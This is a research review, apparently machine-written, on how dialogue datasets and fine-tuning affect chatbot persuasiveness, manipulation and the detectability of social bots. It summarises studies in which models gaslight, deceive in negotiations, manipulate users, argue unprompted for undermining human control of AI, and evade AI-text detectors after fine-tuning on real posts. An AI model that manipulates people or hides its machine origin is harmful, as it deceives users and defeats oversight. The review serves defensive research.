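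| Reward model choosing Llama's replies | 2.32 | 56,283 labelled conversations |
| Reward model choosing commercial models' replies | 0.63 | 56,283 labelled conversations |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 | None |
| Ten times more computing in the model's original training | 1.59 | None for persuasion |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | None for persuasion |

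Instructing the model to rely on facts and evidence increased its persuasiveness about as much as using a reward model trained on more than 56,000 conversations. Switching to a newer version of the same commercial model increased it more than either. This strongly supports the view that most misusers gain more from prompting a good model than from any published corpus.

But a misuser can combine these methods, so that answer is incomplete. The reward model chose among replies that followed the same instruction, so its gain was in addition to any gain from the instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction, training and personal information had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who had initially disagreed, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2.

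The reward model helped commercial models much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' drafts were more alike, which left the reward model less to choose between. Such similarity also makes large synthetic corpora look artificial. If today's downloadable models also produce similar drafts, outcome labels may help them less than they helped Llama 3.1, although a developer could avoid this by having several models write the drafts.

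The figures also come from a rather artificial setting. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through such a conversation otherwise. It is also much easier to change someone's rating on a scale than their vote or what they do with their money. However, a month later, participants who had talked to GPT-4o still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change.

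The team published its code and aggregated data but withheld the raw conversations, a very large collection of dialogue labelled by outcome. It withheld them to protect participants' privacy, not because somebody might train a manipulative bot on the conversations.

### Learning from conversations between models

Wholly synthetic dialogue can clearly teach a weak model something about achieving its goals in conversation. The best-known early example is *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which used a simulated environment called SOTOPIA, where two models play characters with private goals, such as selling something at a good price or persuading a reluctant friend to go on a trip. A judge scores how far each character achieved its goal from 0 to 10.

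Wang and colleagues wanted to improve Mistral-7B, a small open model. In each round, GPT-4 generated 100 social situations, and models acted out each one with ten pairs of characters. GPT-4 scored the conversations, and the researchers kept the better ones. Mistral first learned to imitate GPT-4's high-scoring conversations and then its own, with no person taking part in the training.

In GPT-4's ratings, training raised the model's average score across all 90 test situations from 5.07 to 7.62, equal to GPT-4's own score. On the 14 hardest situations, the trained model scored 5.71 and GPT-4 scored 5.89.

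On those hard situations, human raters gave the trained model 4.29 and GPT-4 5.25, a gap of 0.96 points. The gap was only 0.18 points when GPT-4 did the scoring. The trained model had partly learned what GPT-4 rewards, which isn't quite the same as what people recognise as success. The more the researchers trained on GPT-4's scores, the more those scores exaggerated the improvement.

Human raters also put the trained model well ahead of the original Mistral, scoring it about two points higher on believability and on how well it maintained relationships, so at least part of the improvement was real. This is evidence that a published synthetic corpus could help someone misusing a weak model, though the raters judged finished conversations and nobody tried to persuade them of anything. The original Mistral was also released in 2023. Small downloadable models are now far better to begin with,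 so the same conversations would probably improve them much less.

Later researchers have moved from imitation towards rewards. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, wanted to know which remarks in a conversation had helped, since a good result can follow from a mixture of clever and useless ones. They had a language model read each finished conversation and give every remark a credit between 0 and 1. They then multiplied the credit by the score for the whole conversation:

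reward for a remark = score for the conversation × credit for the remark

If a character scored 8 out of 10 and a remark got half credit, the remark's reward would be 4. Yu and colleagues calculated similar rewards for other qualities, such as maintaining the relationship and learning about the other character, and combined them. They trained a reward model on the results and used it to guide reinforcement learning. The trained agent scored 7.17 on the hard situations and 8.31 overall, higher than earlier methods.

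These are outcome labels of a kind, but a model both assigned the score and divided the credit among the remarks. They could have the same problem that Wang and colleagues found, and dividing a doubtful score doesn't make it more trustworthy. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better deal. If the score mainly reflects whether the character got what it wanted, reinforcement learning may well encourage such claims, even though nobody made deception a goal.

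*One Model, All Roles* (2026) goes further, using a stored corpus only to start the training. The model first trains on about 3,200 prepared examples, then improves by playing every character in new SOTOPIA conversations and learning from the scores. A misuser able to run this kind of training would need a simulator and a scoring method far more than a large collection of published dialogues.

Another result suggests that models may be easier to exploit than people. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) ran a game in which one model requests money from another, which has $100 and instructions to keep it. They trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to imitate 595 turns that two stronger models had produced in games where they obtained money. After training, the share it took from other models rose from 43.6% to 68.0%.

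That is a large gain from imitation, while Hackenburg and colleagues found almost none. The student in the money game was weaker and the task was narrower, which may explain part of the difference. Model listeners probably also have weaknesses that an imitator can learn to exploit, and people probably don't share all of them.

### Training against a simulated listener

A developer who can't afford thousands of human participants can instead use a model to play the person being persuaded. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this method to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The listener, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, rated its support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading the persuader's messages. Reinforcement learning rewarded the persuader when the rating moved in its favour. The claims came from about 2,700 examples in existing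 datasets of human debate.

Training raised the average movement from 0.21 points to 0.38 in three-round conversations, but only from −0.01 to 0.03 with a single message. The improvement carried over to listeners that the persuader had not encountered in training. The trained model moved a Mistral listener by up to 1.67 points, compared with 1.34 before training, and a Qwen listener by up to 0.87, compared with 0.80. So the persuader had learned more than how to exploit a quirk of one listener, though it may have learned to exploit weaknesses that small language models share.

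In the same experiments, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger downloadable model with no special training in persuasion, moved the original listener by 1.27 points. The gain from replacing the small model with DeepSeek-R1 was therefore about six times the gain from training the small model.

The choice of listener made a similar difference. Before training, the small persuader moved the Mistral listener more than six times as much as the Llama one. With results that far apart, neither simulated listener can be a good guide to how far the persuader would move a person. Cheng and You did ask 45 people to review 149 conversations. These reviewers judged that the listener's opinion generally shifted in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount, but the persuader wasn't trying to change the reviewers' own minds.

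Newer methods get more detailed feedback from the simulated listener. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) note that it is hard to tell which moves worked from a single result at the end of a conversation. After every turn, they take three readings of the listener's beliefs from the probabilities it assigns to possible words and use them as rewards.

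Reading a model's internal probabilities solves a problem for training, but no one can take such readings from a human. A persuader trained this way has learned what moves the probabilities of a particular model, and whether the skill transfers to people depends on how closely those probabilities track human reactions. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026), which also trains a persuader on simulated people, warns that simulated users can be biased, drift from their assigned behaviour and react strongly to how their instructions are worded.

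Simulated training is still a risk despite these weaknesses. A developer could use it to teach a model most of what it needs to persuade people, then correct the model with a small number of real conversations, which would cost far less than collecting 56,000. This is probably the strongest reason to worry about model-to-model training, and experiments with people could settle whether it works.

### Side effects of training on persuasion

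Training a model to persuade can change its behaviour in ways its developer didn't intend. Sadab and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive dialogues from public collections and entered it in their money game against fourteen other models. When the fine-tuned model held the $100, it gave away 83.5% on average, compared with 12.4% for the original model.

After fine-tuning, the model's average gift in response to the opening request rose from $4.71 to $29.78, and by the second turn it had given away about half of its money. Sadab and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which the assistant was always the persuader and there were almost no examples of anyone saying no. A second model with the same training gave away 43.0% of its money, the second-highest share in the tournament.

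The training may have helped Qwen3-8B much less when it was asking for money. Across all fifteen models, the best and worst askers differed by only 25 percentage points in the share they took, so fine-tuning can't have added more than that. DeepSeek-R1 was the top-ranked asker, ahead of both persuasion-trained models. Any comparison with the original Qwen3-8B would also overstate the benefit of training, because technical failures ended 35 of the original model's games as asker, about half its total in that role, before it could take anything.

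The amount of money that changed hands depended much more on which model held it than on which model asked for it. The holder's identity explained 47% of the variation in the amount, and the asker's explained 2%. After the researchers removed the most extreme models, the figures were 22% and 4%. The experiment tested models persuading other models, but the results fit the other evidence that special training in persuasion adds less than one might expect.

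Sadab and colleagues haven't fully shown that the missing refusals caused the change in giving money away, because they didn't try a similar collection that included refusals. They also ran the fine-tuned model in compressed form on their own machine and the original through an online service. Those differences could account for some of the jump from 12% to 84%, but seem unlikely to account for all of it.

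Fine-tuning can also make a model try to persuade people when nobody has asked it to. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 arguments for harmless claims, after removing every argument that was meant to be deceptive. They then had a simulated user express doubt about various claims and checked whether the model argued for them without being told to.

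The share of replies that attempted persuasion rose from 23% to 59% for conspiracy theories, from 25% to 33% for claims in favour of undermining human control of AI, and from zero to 4% for plainly harmful claims. It hardly changed for ordinary controversial topics (78% before and 77% after). When Chang and colleagues instead trained the model on replies in the voice of an evil character, it argued for 82% of the plainly harmful claims.

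This experiment measured whether models tried to persuade, not whether they succeeded, so it shows that harmless-looking data can make a model more willing to persuade, but not that it makes the model better at it. The training data also consisted of single arguments, not conversations. Greater willingness is of little use to a misuser, who can usually just instruct a model to persuade. It is most likely to be an unwelcome surprise to honest developers, such as a charity that fine-tunes a fundraising assistant and ends up with one that also defends conspiracy theories. Kaffee and colleagues' definition of dual use wouldn't cover this, because the harm is unintended, but a dataset's maker could still warn about it.

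Dialogues that demonstrate a specific abuse have a more direct effect. In *Can a Large Language Model Be a Gaslighter?*, Li and colleagues (2024) had models write conversations in which one speaker gaslights the other (makes them doubt their own judgement). Three open models fine-tuned on these conversations produced gaslighting replies themselves. Li and colleagues also found that a model can pass a general safety test and still be prone to gaslighting. A test of whether a model obeys dangerous requests would likewise have missed the change in Qwen3-8B, because a request for a donation is not dangerous.

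The gaslighting study is the clearest case of synthetic conversations teaching a model to manipulate. It shows that the model will write manipulative text, but does not show that the text works on people. The effect is also hard to measure well, because Contro and colleagues' annotators could barely agree on what counted as gaslighting.

### Training models to resist and to deceive less

The same methods can make models safer. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on safe versions of their gaslighting conversations, which made the models more resistant without much loss of general usefulness. Publishing the harmful conversations together with the safe ones therefore helps developers defend their models, although it also gives misusers examples to copy.

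Sadab and colleagues got a much bigger defensive effect by training a small model to imitate only 842 turns in which two strong models had refused to give away any money. The share of its money that the small model gave away fell from 94.8% to 1.0%. Even the asker that had learned from successful games got only 2.1% from it, compared with 99.0% from the untrained version.

However, the game rewards refusing everything. A real assistant that approves refunds would have to grant good requests and reject bad ones, and this training doesn't teach it to tell them apart. The result could help stop a manipulative bot from emptying a purchasing agent's budget, but it doesn't protect people, such as a pensioner on the phone to a fraudster.

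In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning on simulated dialogue to make models less deceptive. They scored each conversation partly by how far it left the listener's beliefs from the truth. Deceptive behaviour fell by about 78% compared with other models trained to follow instructions. A malicious developer could presumably reward deception instead, so the choice of reward matters more here than the conversations.

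Training for social success can also reduce harm by accident. Wang and colleagues tested their model in a scene where one character wants to injure somebody and the other wants to prevent it. The original Mistral went ahead with the plan in every conversation, while the fully trained version did so in 44%, the same as GPT-4. But the version trained only to imitate GPT-4 also went ahead every time, and it used more toxic words than the original. This is weak evidence in either direction, because it comes from a single scene with nine conversations per model.

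### What each kind of corpus adds

In these experiments, only outcome-labelled dialogue with real people clearly made a chatbot better at persuading real people. It worked only when used to train a reward model, since imitating the best conversations achieved almost nothing. This strengthens the case for controlling such data, but only somewhat, because a simple instruction produced about the same gain.

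Some data on what persuades people is already public. On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, users mark the replies that changed their minds, and University of Zurich researchers fine-tuned a model on such replies for a covert experiment there. These marks are a cruder measure than asking people to rate their views before and after, but they come from real people and are free to collect.

Training on conversations that are labelled with manipulation tactics or that imitate an abuse mainly changes what a model is willing to write. This matters when the model would otherwise refuse, but it matters less to a misuser who can already download a model with weak safeguards. None of these studies showed that a model trained on examples of a tactic uses it more effectively on people.

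There is less evidence on ordinary synthetic conversation. *SOTOPIA-π* suggests that training on it can bring a weak model closer to the level of the stronger model that wrote the conversations. A malicious user who can download the stronger model doesn't need to train a weaker one. Training might still save money for someone who wants to run thousands of accounts on small models, but it wouldn't give them a new ability.

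Before their persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained their Llama models on 100,000 general, model-written conversations from UltraChat. The 7.3-point starting effect therefore comes from models already trained on synthetic dialogue. Participants didn't talk to versions without that training, so the results don't show whether it changed how persuasive the models were.

A direct test would compare four versions of one current downloadable model, each given the same instructions and a separate group of participants. The first version would be unmodified, and the second would be fine-tuned on ordinary synthetic conversations. The third would use a reward model trained on simulated listeners, and the fourth would use one trained on real people's changes of opinion. With the precision that Hackenburg and colleagues achieved for fine-tuning, the experiment would have an 80% chance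 of detecting a gain of about 0.6 points. Participants in that study each talked to one chatbot alone, so a test relevant to social bots would also need a group setting.

The comparison between simulated and real listeners matters most to the decision about release. If agents trained on rewards from simulated listeners persuaded people nearly as well as agents trained on real people's responses, synthetic data would be more dangerous than it now looks. But withholding it would also achieve less, because anyone with a decent model could simulate the listeners themselves. If simulated rewards worked badly, records of how real people responded would remain scarce and valuable, and controlling access to them would be more worthwhile.

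## Whether trained bots can be told from people, and whether released data helps

A social bot can do harm without being especially persuasive, as long as readers take it for a person. Training on real people's posts clearly makes a bot more convincing in this way. Training on synthetic conversations would probably help much less, because a model that imitates another model also picks up the habits that make machine text recognizable. Defenders can learn from published data too, but mainly how to catch bots that write like the ones in the data.

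### Fine-tuning on real posts

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, studied astroturfing, the faking of widespread support or opposition. Fact-checking doesn't catch it, because the posts may express ordinary opinions and misrepresent only how many people hold them. The researchers generated 505,159 short posts in the style of X (formerly Twitter) on 11 divisive topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. For comparison, they used 11,000 real posts from before March 2022, when people were much less likely to be posting AI text.

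The researchers generated some posts with ordinary OpenAI and Meta models and others with versions they had fine-tuned on real posts. They recruited 250 people online to judge whether individual posts came from a person or an AI. People were right 61.2% of the time when the AI posts came from OpenAI's unmodified GPT-4o, and 53.9% of the time when they came from a fine-tuned GPT-4o. Guessing would have scored 50%.

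People did about as badly in a newer study published in PNAS. Its 1,122 participants picked out AI posts about the 2024 US presidential debate in 58.6% of comparisons, according to SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026). Europa Press' *Los usuarios apenas distinguen las publicaciones políticas creadas por IA* (2026) attributes the study to researchers at Georgetown University. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told SMC España that some of the supposedly human posts may also have been AI-generated. If so, the participants were somewhat better at the task than their score suggests.

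Software did far better than people in the tests by Dawkins and colleagues, but only when it had been trained on the right examples. The table shows how often each judge correctly told real posts from posts by GPT-4o.

| Judge | Unmodified GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.2% | 53.9% |
| Detector trained on the same model's posts | 99.6% | 71.9% |
| Detector trained on unmodified GPT-4o's posts | 99.6% | 50.5% |
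| Detectors trained on other fine-tuned models' posts | 68% to 82% | 60% to 69% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |

Unmodified GPT-4o wrote longer posts than people do and used far more emojis. The fine-tuned version barely differed from people on either measure, so post length and emoji use would be of little help in detecting it.

The experiment shows that people's own writing is good material for imitating people, which is not very surprising. The size of the effect is more surprising, since GPTZero went from nearly always right to no better than chance. Because the fine-tuned models learned from real posts, the experiment doesn't show that synthetic conversations would disguise a bot equally well.

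### Why another study found lasting differences

Fine-tuning looks much less powerful in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* by Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025). They had nine downloadable models write one-sentence replies to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Each reply had to imitate a particular user or, on Bluesky, a cluster of similar users. There were about 800 users and clusters in total, with 20 replies for each.

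For each model, the researchers trained a classifier on equal numbers of its replies and real messages, then tested it on new messages. The classifier was right at least 85% of the time when the models worked from a description of the user. Several methods for making the replies more human reduced its accuracy, but it was still right 70% to 80% of the time.

Fine-tuning contributed to that improvement inconsistently, making some models harder to detect and others easier. The models that gained most had already been through instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Models without instruction tuning were harder to detect before fine-tuning, which sometimes made them easier to detect.

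Emotional tone was the most persistent difference between the models and people. Measures of toxicity and of positive or negative feeling still helped to tell them apart after most other differences had shrunk. Participants in the PNAS study seem to have had a similar intuition, since they tended to attribute negative posts to people and positive ones to AI.

The two sets of results are closer than they look. The classifier that Pagan and colleagues used was always trained on examples from the model it was judging. When Dawkins and colleagues trained a detector the same way, it was right 72% to 86% of the time on their fine-tuned models, which is at least as accurate as the classifier in the Pagan study. The alarming figures from Dawkins and colleagues come from detectors that were not trained on the fine-tuned model's output, and someone running a covert campaign is unlikely to supply any.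 So the text probably still contains signs of its origin, but a defender may not know what they are.

The two teams also measured the effect of fine-tuning from different baselines. Dawkins and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model with one that had only been asked for a post, while Pagan and colleagues added fine-tuning last, after other adjustments had already removed many of the differences. The models that Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned were also all assistants, the type that benefited most in the other study. Their posts were all in the style of X, which Pagan and colleagues found the easiest platform to imitate, with Reddit the hardest.

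Pagan and colleagues also found that the replies that were hardest to detect tended to be less similar to what the real user had said. This is a serious problem for social scientists who want to simulate people, but a much smaller one for astroturfers, who want a bot to push a message and don't care what a particular user would have written.

Neither study provides much evidence about the best models of late 2026. Most of the models that Pagan and colleagues tested have four to eight billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter Llama was no harder to detect than the small models, which is weak evidence that scale alone doesn't make a model harder to detect.

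Nor did either team fine-tune a model on synthetic conversations. But if instruction tuning makes a model easier to recognise, the assistant style probably helps make machine text easier to detect. Assistants also write most synthetic corpora, so a bot trained on one would presumably absorb more of that style. A classifier could still very easily separate real tutoring sessions from those that Asthana and colleagues generated with a 2026 model. A synthetic corpus might nevertheless help a bot learn things that a single post doesn't show, such as whom to answer in a group and when.

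### What a detector learns from generated examples

Researchers have hoped for some time that synthetic data would help them catch bots. In the overview *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, Ferrara (2023) suggests using AI agents to generate data for training and testing detectors.

To train a detector, researchers collect human and machine text, label each piece, and adjust a model until it predicts the labels well. They try to match the topics, because if all the machine text were about abortion and all the human text about football, the detector would learn to distinguish the topics. Even with matched topics, it learns whatever differences separate the two sets, which may be general signs of machine writing or only one model's frequent use of emojis.

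In experiments by Dawkins and colleagues, a detector trained on text from unmodified GPT-4o also worked on other unmodified models, but not on fine-tuned ones. Its accuracy was 87% on the smallest unmodified Llama model, 94% on a larger one and 99.5% on GPT-4o-mini, evidently because their text had many features in common. On every fine-tuned model, its accuracy was between 50% and 52%.

They conclude that these methods can't detect a privately fine-tuned model, even when the defender has closely related models to learn from. That seems a little too pessimistic. Detectors trained on posts from other fine-tuned models scored between 60% and 69% on the fine-tuned GPT-4o, not far below the 72% scored by the detector trained on that model's own posts. A defender who fine-tunes a few models could therefore recover a good part of the lost accuracy. These scores probably overstate what a real defender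 could achieve, because all the fine-tuned models were trained on the same collection of real posts, and a real defender wouldn't know which posts the attacker had used.

Text from unmodified models mostly trains a detector to catch unmodified models. Releasing it still helps defenders somewhat, because a less careful operator may well use such a model. Text from fine-tuned models is more useful against a careful operator, and Dawkins and colleagues made theirs available to other researchers. They argue that malicious actors are probably fine-tuning models already. Their release also seems unlikely to help an attacker much, because someone who wants a bot to sound human can train it on human posts.

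Published examples also go out of date. The text detector in *Synthetic Politics* (2025), a study of AI-generated political content on X, builds on a method that learned from 8,000 election claims written by people and by three open models (Llama, Falcon and Mistral). Such a detector can check millions of posts cheaply, but it might miss most of a campaign if the operator used a different or privately fine-tuned model, and the researchers would have no easy way to find out.

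Unlike bot detectors, detectors for scams, manipulation and bullying look for what a message does, such as threatening or pressuring someone, and it doesn't much matter whether a machine wrote it. Synthetic dialogue might therefore be more useful for these detectors than for bot detectors, since a message can be threatening even when it's written in an assistant's style.

The *SynBullying* results are discouraging because Kazemi and colleagues' classifiers learned much less from synthetic chats than from role-played ones. Role-play isn't real bullying, so the classifiers might perform differently on actual abuse. The weakness may be specific to bullying, which depends on slang and shared history in a way that a request for bank details doesn't. A scam detector could plausibly learn more from synthetic calls, but the bullying results are a good reason to test it on real calls before relying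 on it.

### Judging accounts and campaigns

A detector with 72% accuracy is close to useless for deciding what to do about one post. Suppose 500 of 10,000 posts come from bots, and the detector correctly classifies 72% of the bot posts and 72% of the human posts. It flags 360 bot posts and 2,660 human posts, so 88% of the posts it flags were written by people.

A platform could instead look at 20 posts from each account and act only when the detector flags more than half. If the detector's errors are independent across posts, this rule catches about 97% of bots and wrongly flags about 1% of people. Among 10,000 accounts with 500 bots, it would flag about 485 bots and 95 people, so roughly one in six flagged accounts would belong to a person.

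Independence is an optimistic assumption, because detectors will repeatedly flag a person whose normal style resembles machine text. Dawkins and colleagues warn that detectors may be biased against some demographic groups and people with different language skills. They also point out that somebody may legitimately use AI to write in a language they don't know well. So even correctly identifying text as machine-written doesn't prove that the account is a bot.

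Many posts taken together are still much better evidence than one, and an account supplies other evidence as well. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, combine three kinds:

- profile information, such as the account's age, description and number of followers;
- the order in which it writes original posts, reposts others and replies;
- its posts, including the scores that two existing AI-text detectors give them.

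To analyze the order of an account's actions, the software writes one letter for each action and compresses the resulting string, as a computer does when it makes a zip file. An account that alternates between posting and replying in a fixed pattern produces a string that compresses very well. People's activity is usually less regular, so their strings compress less. To analyze the posts, the software summarizes detector scores across the whole account, using measures such as the average, the spread and the share of high scores, rather than relying on any one score.

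Wang and colleagues report accuracies of 98.46% and 97.50% on two public datasets, but these figures probably exaggerate how well the method would work on a live platform. One dataset combines AI-driven accounts found on Twitter with human accounts from several older collections, some from 2017 to 2019. A classifier given account creation dates could partly be learning which collection each account came from. The other dataset, BotSim-24, comes from a simulation, so a high score shows that the software can recognise that simulation's bots.

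BotSim-24 is also a good example of released synthetic data helping defenders. It records simulated accounts interacting over several rounds, so Wang and colleagues could study behaviour as well as text. A conversation corpus could be useful in the same way, but only if it records who answered whom and in what order, rather than just isolated messages.

Behavioural evidence matters for the release dispute because a conversation corpus mainly changes what a bot writes, not its account's history or connections.

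A defender can also look for whole campaigns. Older campaigns often repeated nearly the same text, so investigators could find them by searching for clusters of similar messages. *Lost in Transformation* explains that language models undermine this method because they can word one message in many ways. It finds that even an unreliable classifier can reveal a campaign that spreads a lot of artificial content at once. A sudden rise in flagged messages on one topic stands out even if many flags are wrong.

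*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026, PLOS ONE) develops this idea. The study planted GPT-generated messages in real streams of social media posts, so that it was known which messages were planted, and compared several detectors. The best was based on RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that researchers often adapt for classification. Combining its results by time, user and topic revealed clear patterns of the planted campaigns.

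Applied to real data from the 2024 US presidential election, the method showed increasing AI-generated content and coordinated activity. This is weaker evidence than the planted campaigns, because nobody has a list of which election posts came from AI. Some of the increase could reflect real supporters using chatbots to polish their posts, or new topics that the detector handled badly. But AI content probably did increase during that period, and the tests with planted campaigns give some reason to trust the method when a campaign is large enough.

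The planted messages are synthetic data used for defense. They let researchers measure what a detection method misses, which real streams don't allow. But a method that finds campaigns written by GPT may not find those written by a model fine-tuned on real posts.

The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much AI text is in circulation. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) uses a commercial detector called Pangram to compare candidates and states over time, and explicitly doesn't aim to give certain verdicts on individual documents. This is a sensible use of an imperfect detector, but the result depends on knowing its error rates. Let o be the share of posts that a detector flags, f the share of human posts it flags by mistake, and t the share of AI posts it catches. The true share of AI posts is then:

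p = (o − f) / (t − f)

If a detector flags 10% of all posts and wrongly flags 3% of human ones, the true share of AI posts is about 8% if it catches 90% of them, but about 12% if it catches only 60%. If it can't distinguish a fine-tuned model's posts from people's at all, it flags them at the same 3% rate, and the estimate counts them as human. A detector can therefore estimate ordinary AI use well while missing the covert campaigns that people worry about most.

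### Who gains more from each kind of corpus

Attackers have a basic advantage because they need only one model whose output a detector misses. They can also test their bots against a public detector before deploying them, so defenders have good reason to keep some of their detectors and test data private. But defenders can see far more than single messages, and platforms can see the most.

Releasing ordinary synthetic group conversations doesn't help bot-makers or defenders much. Real posts are better material for disguising a bot, and they are already easy to get, as the many copies of the Bluesky data showed. Publishing synthetic conversations in place of real ones may even leave bot-makers with slightly worse material. Defenders can generate similar text themselves, so they benefit mainly from having a common test for comparing detectors. This benefit seems enough to justify release when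 the risk is this small.

Dialogues labelled with manipulation tactics probably help defenders more than attackers. An attacker can ask a model to apply pressure without giving it examples, while a defender needs labelled examples to train a detector and find out what it misses. But annotators agree poorly on labels such as gaslighting, which limits the benefit because a detector can't be more reliable than the labels used to test it.

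The balance is harder to judge for dialogues that imitate a specific abuse. The bullying results suggest that synthetic examples are better for exposing a detector's weaknesses than for training it. A dataset's creators can get most of that benefit without releasing it publicly, either by sharing it with platforms and research groups or by testing those groups' detectors on it. Controlled sharing looks clearly better than open release for grooming dialogues, but for common scams the choice would make little difference to scammers or to those trying to detect them.

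Outcome-labelled dialogue favours attackers most. Training a reward model requires data on which replies changed people's minds, and Hackenburg and colleagues showed that this information can make a chatbot more persuasive. A record of whether a message worked is less useful for detection, because it gives little indication of who wrote the message or what tactic it used. Such records could help a platform decide which kinds of message to look at first, but published averages would be enough for that, without the conversations themselves.

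## How manipulative chatbots behave with one person

Ordinary chatbots will manipulate people when told to, and experiments show they can change what people believe, reveal and pay for. But recognisably manipulative tactics, such as guilt-tripping, seem to add little to their success. The largest effects on opinion come from chatbots that argue openly and make a great many claims, whether or not all of them are true.

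### What researchers count as manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as avoiding that process by deceiving them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, from Google DeepMind, treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion that gets around a person's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. *The Hidden Puppet Master* puts more weight on the chatbot secretly pursuing a goal that the user has no reason to suspect.

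These approaches can give different answers. Suppose a chatbot secretly steers someone towards sleeping more, using only accurate facts. The hidden goal suggests manipulation, but an annotator looking for pressure tactics would find nothing to mark. If a chatbot selling insurance frightens the customer, the annotator would mark that tactic even though the chatbot never hid its goal.

The DeepMind researchers also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the attempt to bypass someone's reasoning, which they consider wrong even if it fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt changes what the person believes or does, to their disadvantage. A reader can look for process harm in a transcript, but measuring outcome harm requires studying real people, and much of the published data on manipulative chatbots covers only process harm.

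### Manipulation in simulated conversations

Contro and colleagues measured process harm in *ChatbotManip*. Their seven annotators had to pass a test that included matching tactics to their definitions. They then read each conversation and rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the chatbot was manipulative in general and that it used each of the seven tactics.

The annotators found manipulation in about 84% of the conversations where the researchers had asked the chatbot to manipulate, 75% of those where they had asked it only to persuade, and 10% of those where they had asked it only to be helpful. A company that asks for a persuasive sales assistant might therefore get a manipulative one without meaning to.

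The 75% figure may be somewhat inflated. Gaslighting was the most common tactic in those conversations, at 56%, well ahead of playing on fear (27%) and guilt-tripping (26%). The annotators agreed poorly on gaslighting, perhaps because the definition was broad enough to cover many ordinary arguments that someone is mistaken. But they agreed much better on manipulation in general, so the result can't be mostly noise.

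Contro and colleagues then tested whether software could detect the manipulation. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged conversations that are manipulative with the share of manipulative conversations that get flagged. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.91 on manipulation in general, and a much smaller model trained on the dataset scored 0.81. Averaged across the general label and the separate tactics, both models scored only about 0.6.

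Even the general scores are less impressive than they look. Annotators marked roughly two thirds of the conversations as manipulative, so a program that flagged everything would score about 0.80. The published figures also imply that Gemini wrongly flagged nearly 30% of the conversations that weren't manipulative. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 conversations on a real service were manipulative, Gemini would catch about 96 of them and raise about 2,900 false alarms. It would probably do better in practice, because many of the dataset's non-manipulative conversations came from chatbots told to persuade or manipulate. Contro and colleagues conclude that these classifiers aren't ready for real oversight.

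*ChatbotManip* is a public corpus of manipulative dialogue, and the paper considers the risk that someone might train a model on it. It argues that the corpus is too small to be much use for that, and that better detection is worth the risk. The argument from size is weak, since Sadab and colleagues greatly changed how a small model played their money game using only 595 example turns. The paper's main result is a better defence of releasing the data. If ordinary models manipulate 84% of the time when asked to, someone who wants a manipulative bot has little need for examples.

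The dataset can't show whether any of this manipulation would work. One model wrote both sides of each conversation, so when the "user" gave in, that was the model's output and not a real person's reaction.

### Whether the tactics work on people

The DeepMind study measured both the tactics and their effects, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion, then either exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards. Afterwards they gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. The experiments covered three subjects:

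- In public policy, participants could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group.
- In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then invest some of their bonus the same way.
- In health, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end.

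One version of the chatbot was told to use manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal. Another had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, a language model checked the replies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other.

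On policy, both chatbots changed more opinions and got more people to sign petitions than the cards did, but neither did reliably better than the other, despite the large difference in their behaviour. In finance, the same was true for switching sides and investing the bonus, although the manipulative chatbot was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards. In health, the manipulative chatbot got more people to switch sides than either the cards or the other chatbot did.

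The health and finance results are consistent with the view that manipulation works. But the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it isn't clear that tactics produced the extra success in health and finance. The two chatbots also had different rules about honesty. Because the cards were slanted too, a chatbot that did no better than the cards may still have changed people's minds.

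People were less likely to move in the direction the chatbot was pushing in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other people. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of tactics and outcomes they compared. A chatbot may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting, in which case the appeal didn't cause the failure.

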